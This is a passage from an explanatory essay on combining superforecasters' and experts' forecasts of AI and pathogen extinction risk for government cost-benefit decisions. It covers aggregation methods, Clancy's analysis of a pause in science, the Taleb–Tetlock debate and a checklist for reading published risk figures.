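Taking the median of everyone's forecasts favours the larger group even more. The median of 117 forecasts is the 59th from the bottom. If all 29 experts had said 50%, the median would have been the forecast of the 59th-lowest of the 88 superforecasters, who is only about two thirds of the way up that group. That forecast would be about 0.7%, on the earlier guess that beliefs within a group have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds. If all the experts had said zero, the median would have been about 0.2%. With 88 experts and 29 superforecasters, the median would have favoured the experts in the same way.

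To calculate expected deaths, a policymaker who thinks each group has an even chance of being right should use the plain average, 1.69%. If she gives the experts only a 25% chance of being right, the weighted average is 1.04%. The geometric mean doesn't correspond to any such judgment about which group is right. It may still be a good estimate if both groups are making errors of similar size, in log-odds, around the same true value, but she would have to defend that assumption.

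### When the disagreement matters for a decision

In a world of 8 billion people, a government measure that removed a tenth of the risk of AI extinction would prevent about 3 million deaths in expectation if the superforecasters' median is right (8 billion × 0.38% × 0.1), and 24 million if the experts' median is right. For illustration, each life can be valued at $1 million, the figure that a study of COVID-19 research, cited by Clancy, used for the average person in the world.

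| Figure the government uses | Risk | Expected deaths prevented | Worth $1 trillion? | Worth $10 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.38% | 3.0 million | Yes | No |
| Head-count average | 1.03% | 8.2 million | Yes | No |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.07% | 8.6 million | Yes | No |
| Plain average | 1.69% | 13.5 million | Yes | Yes |
| Expert median | 3% | 24 million | Yes | Yes |

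A $1 trillion measure is worthwhile under all of these risk estimates. A $10 trillion measure is worthwhile only if the risk is above 1.25%, and the two groups' estimates fall on either side of that threshold. The three ways of combining the estimates also give results on both sides of it, so a statistician's choice of average could decide the policy without anyone noticing.

The eightfold disagreement therefore matters only for measures that cost between about $3 trillion and $24 trillion, and only for those is it worth paying to find out which group is right. If the policymaker thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right, the $10 trillion measure has an expected net benefit of $3.5 trillion. If she could learn which group was right before deciding, she would adopt the measure only in the experts' case, and the expected net benefit would rise to $7 trillion. The answer would therefore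 be worth up to $3.5 trillion to her. For the $1 trillion measure it would be worth nothing, because she would go ahead either way.

The limits of $3 trillion and $24 trillion assume that the measure removes a tenth of the risk. If it removed only a fiftieth, the $1 trillion version would still be worth its cost on the experts' figure, but not on the superforecasters'. Officials may know even less about a measure's effectiveness than about the risk. The example also doesn't count future generations, which would raise the measure's value, or discount deaths decades away, which would lower it.

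XPT participants showed that people can agree on what to do without agreeing on the risk. Hadshar reports surveys that asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different disasters. Both groups gave AI the largest share. But when asked to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending, superforecasters put nuclear risk first in the post-tournament survey. Hadshar attributes the difference to their belief that AI was underfunded relative to what others were already spending.

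A forecaster may also give a low estimate because she expects governments to adopt the policies that the estimate seems to make unnecessary. One reason XPT teams gave for low AI risk was that governments would regulate AI successfully. Another was that people wouldn't give it control of critical systems. If a superforecaster who gives 0.38% is assuming that governments will act, officials would need a separate forecast of the risk if governments do nothing.

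### Clancy's use of both groups' figures

Clancy used the two groups' estimates in a full cost-benefit analysis. He asked whether speeding up science does more good than harm if it also brings forward a "time of perils", when small groups can engineer deadly viruses. He compared the world as it is with one that pauses science for a year. The pause would delay the danger by a year but also leave incomes about 0.25% lower in all later years and slow the rise in life expectancy.

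Clancy first considered only the added risk of dying and left out the end of civilization. On that basis, speeding up science is worthwhile if the time of perils raises each person's yearly risk of death by less than 0.13% to 0.15%. The superforecasters' forecasts imply an increase of 0.0021%, and the biosecurity experts' forecasts imply 0.0385%. These estimates differ by a factor of 18, but both are well below the limit. The table gives the results from the version of the model that Clancy prefers.

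| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly risk of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Benefit of $1 of science, compared with giving $1 to someone on $50,000 a year | 68 times | 48 times |
| Added yearly risk of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| How much the long-run future must be worth for a pause to be better | 18,967 years of today's world welfare | 95 years |

Extinction changes the result because it would also destroy the value of humanity's long-run future. On the experts' figures, a pause is better if that future is worth more than 95 years of the present world's welfare, and many people would accept that it is. On the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth more than about 19,000 years of that welfare.

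Clancy translates these numbers into discount rates, which measure how much less a benefit counts for each year it lies in the future. If the future resembles the present but slowly gets richer, a pause is the better choice under the experts' figures at any rate below about 1.4% a year, but under the superforecasters' figures only at rates below about 0.05%. US government guidance from 2023 uses 1.1% for the longest-run effects. At that rate, pausing is better under the experts' figures, and carrying on is better under the superforecasters'.

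He kept the groups separate until the end, when he sided mostly with the superforecasters. Besides the two reasons discussed earlier, he cites the thin evidence on track records. In a 2014 study, the midpoints of experts' forecasts implied 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022 by the groups they considered, and apparently one took place. This is weak evidence that experts are too pessimistic, because if 2.75 was the right expectation and the attacks were independent, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of one attack or none.

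Clancy recommends working on faster science and lower risk as separate goals. He acknowledges that large enough losses in the 6% of cases where faster science isn't worth the extinction risk could dominate the decision. But he declines to combine everything into one answer because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far from experience.

In a rough calculation with Clancy's equations, giving the experts a 25% chance of being right lowers the value at which a pause becomes better from about 19,000 years of present welfare to about 500. Clancy also thinks there is an even chance that it is too late for a pause to delay the danger, and an even chance that faster science would help to end it. If both possibilities remove the extinction cost, the figure rises to about 2,000 years, which is still far closer to the experts' answer than to the superforecasters'. With stakes this large, a policymaker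 who mostly believes the superforecasters' low estimate of the risk may still have to act largely on the experts' higher one.

The numbers are reported more precisely than their inputs justify. Only 14 biosecurity experts took part. The forecasts of extinction from engineered pathogens came from a single survey after the tournament because, as Hadshar explains, the funders worried that discussing the subject could spread dangerous information. Clancy then had to convert forecasts for a few dates into yearly risks and make assumptions, such as that a pandemic killing between 1% and 10% of people kills 2% on average.

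### Advice written for governments

Most policy debates don't state their assumptions this clearly. Karger told 80,000 Hours that congressional hearings and workshops on AI tend to assume the risk is big enough to matter, but that people rarely say what number they start from.

Some advice to governments comes from joint reviews of the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the most prominent example, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. Writing a report together can narrow disagreement without any prize, if contributors settle on wording that everyone can accept. Readers of any joint report should therefore check whether it gives each camp's estimate or only wording acceptable to both.

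In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available. But Lohn reminds policymakers that they don't have to ask for probabilities, and recommends other tools for handling uncertainty. The decision example suggests a small change to the usual question. An official could work out that a measure is worthwhile if the risk is above 1.25%, then ask each group whether the risk is above or below that and why. People who can't choose between 2% and 5% could still answer, because both are above 1.25%.

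### Taleb and Tetlock on extreme risks

Some critics think tournaments shouldn't inform decisions about extreme risks. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) made this case about COVID-19 in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*. A quantity is fat-tailed if rare, enormous values account for much of the total, as with deaths in pandemics and wars. They argue that for such risks, policymakers can know the chance of crossing a threshold and still know little about the harm beyond it.

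Suppose two forecasters both say there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills more than 80 million people. The first thinks each doubling of the death toll cuts the chance to a quarter of what it was, and the second thinks it cuts the chance only to about 70% of what it was. Even if deaths can't exceed 8 billion, the first forecaster's view implies about 1.6 million expected deaths from such pandemics, and the second's about 15 million. They would get identical scores in a tournament that included only the threshold question.

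In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) give a formula for expected harm, simplified from Taleb's more formal *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019). Expected harm above a threshold equals the threshold times the probability of crossing it, plus a second term for harm in excess of the threshold. With fat tails, the second term can be much larger than the first. They conclude that skill at forecasting the probability provides no information about the expected harm.

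The objection applies less to extinction than to catastrophe. Extinction would leave fewer than 5,000 people, so the number of deaths among people now alive is almost fixed. An AI catastrophe could kill anywhere from 800 million people to nearly everyone. If extinction counts as part of catastrophe, the superforecasters' medians for the two outcomes by 2100 imply 44 million to 170 million expected deaths, and the experts' imply 312 million to 960 million. Because the forecasts don't specify how severe a catastrophe would be, the top of each group's range is three to four times the bottom, but the two ranges don't overlap.

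Tetlock, Lu and Mellers argue in *False Dichotomy Alert* that forecasting and precaution are separate jobs. They use signal detection theory, which measures how well someone tells real threats from false ones. Forecasters who sound the alarm more readily catch more real threats but also raise more false alarms. In their illustration, based roughly on results from earlier tournaments, superforecasters who catch 84% of real threats also sound the alarm on 50% of false ones. Ordinary forecasters who catch the same share sound it on 67% of false ones. Better forecasting can therefore reduce false alarms without missing more real threats, but policymakers still have to decide how many false alarms they will tolerate.

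Those rates come from questions whose outcomes had a 10% to 90% chance. For rarer threats, even good rates produce many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 possible threats are real, the superforecasters would catch about eight and raise 495 false alarms, while ordinary forecasters would raise 663 false alarms. Tetlock and colleagues accept that the benefits of their methods probably shrink towards zero as events get rarer. In the XPT article, Karger and colleagues also acknowledge limits to how well skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events.

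Taleb and his co-authors want to reverse the burden of proof for risks that can spread through a whole system and threaten survival, requiring evidence that something is safe before it goes ahead. They think more uncertainty strengthens the case for caution, just as doubts about a pilot's skill are a reason to get off the plane before takeoff. They limit this rule to systemic risks that multiply, as infections do, because they accept that some claims of risk are frivolous.

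Tetlock and colleagues reply that separating serious claims from frivolous ones requires a judgment of probability, whether or not anyone states it. Without that judgment, anybody with a frightening enough story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. This is their best argument, and Taleb and colleagues don't really answer it in their 2023 reply. Instead, they deny that the two approaches complement each other and ask for proof that better probabilities help decision makers. They question whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference.

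The difference in forecasts would affect a decision if the threshold for action lay at 16%, but otherwise it probably wouldn't. Tetlock and his co-authors chose a more favourable example, in which a president raises his estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10% after briefings in autumn 2019. A tenfold change is likely to cross the threshold for some useful measure, such as buying masks. The gap between the XPT's two groups on AI extinction is almost as large.

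Taleb's preferred method, extreme value theory, is also hard to apply to AI because it estimates the shape of the tail from past extremes. There are records of many pandemics and wars, but there has never been an AI catastrophe to measure. That leaves the precautionary rule, which may well be right about whether to act but gives a finance ministry no way to choose between spending $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

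### One number or a range

Someone eventually has to choose a single value for the spreadsheet, and it is better to do so openly. If a government publishes only the two medians, supporters of a measure will quote 3% and opponents 0.38%. An agreed figure also lets departments compare AI with pandemics on the same basis and makes changes easy to follow. Karger compares risk forecasts to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s.

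An average of the two groups' medians gives readers less information than the medians themselves, from which they can calculate the average. The average also doesn't show whether the groups fall on opposite sides of the threshold, which is what an official most needs to know. And as Karger told 80,000 Hours, policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from strangers. They can question the estimates more easily if they see both medians and the reasons behind each.

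The stronger case is for publishing the range and letting each user state the weights behind any average. The range needs careful labelling because 0.38% and 3% are the superforecaster and expert medians, not lower and upper limits, and the two groups' forecasts overlap. On biological risk, Clancy estimates that the experts' central forecast is close to that of a superforecaster at the 90th percentile. A government that wants to know how high the risk might be should ask for each group's 10th and 90th percentiles as well as its median.

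### A checklist for any published figure

1. Find the exact event and the final date. Extinction, catastrophe and "existential catastrophe" can differ by a factor of several.
2. Check whether people gave their own forecast or predicted what others would say.
3. Find out who answered, how many they were, how the organisers recruited them, and when they answered.
4. Find out what earned money. If one number served as both the forecast and the bid for a matching prize, the true spread of beliefs is probably wider than the published one.
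5. Look for the method of combining answers, including any extra weight for people who predicted others well. Ask for each group's median and percentiles.
6. Check what the forecasters assumed about AI progress and government action. Assuming rapid instead of slow progress raised the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert estimate for 2100 fivefold.
7. Work out the risk at which the decision would change. If every credible estimate is on the same side, go ahead without settling the dispute. If they fall on both sides, state how much weight each group gets and why.
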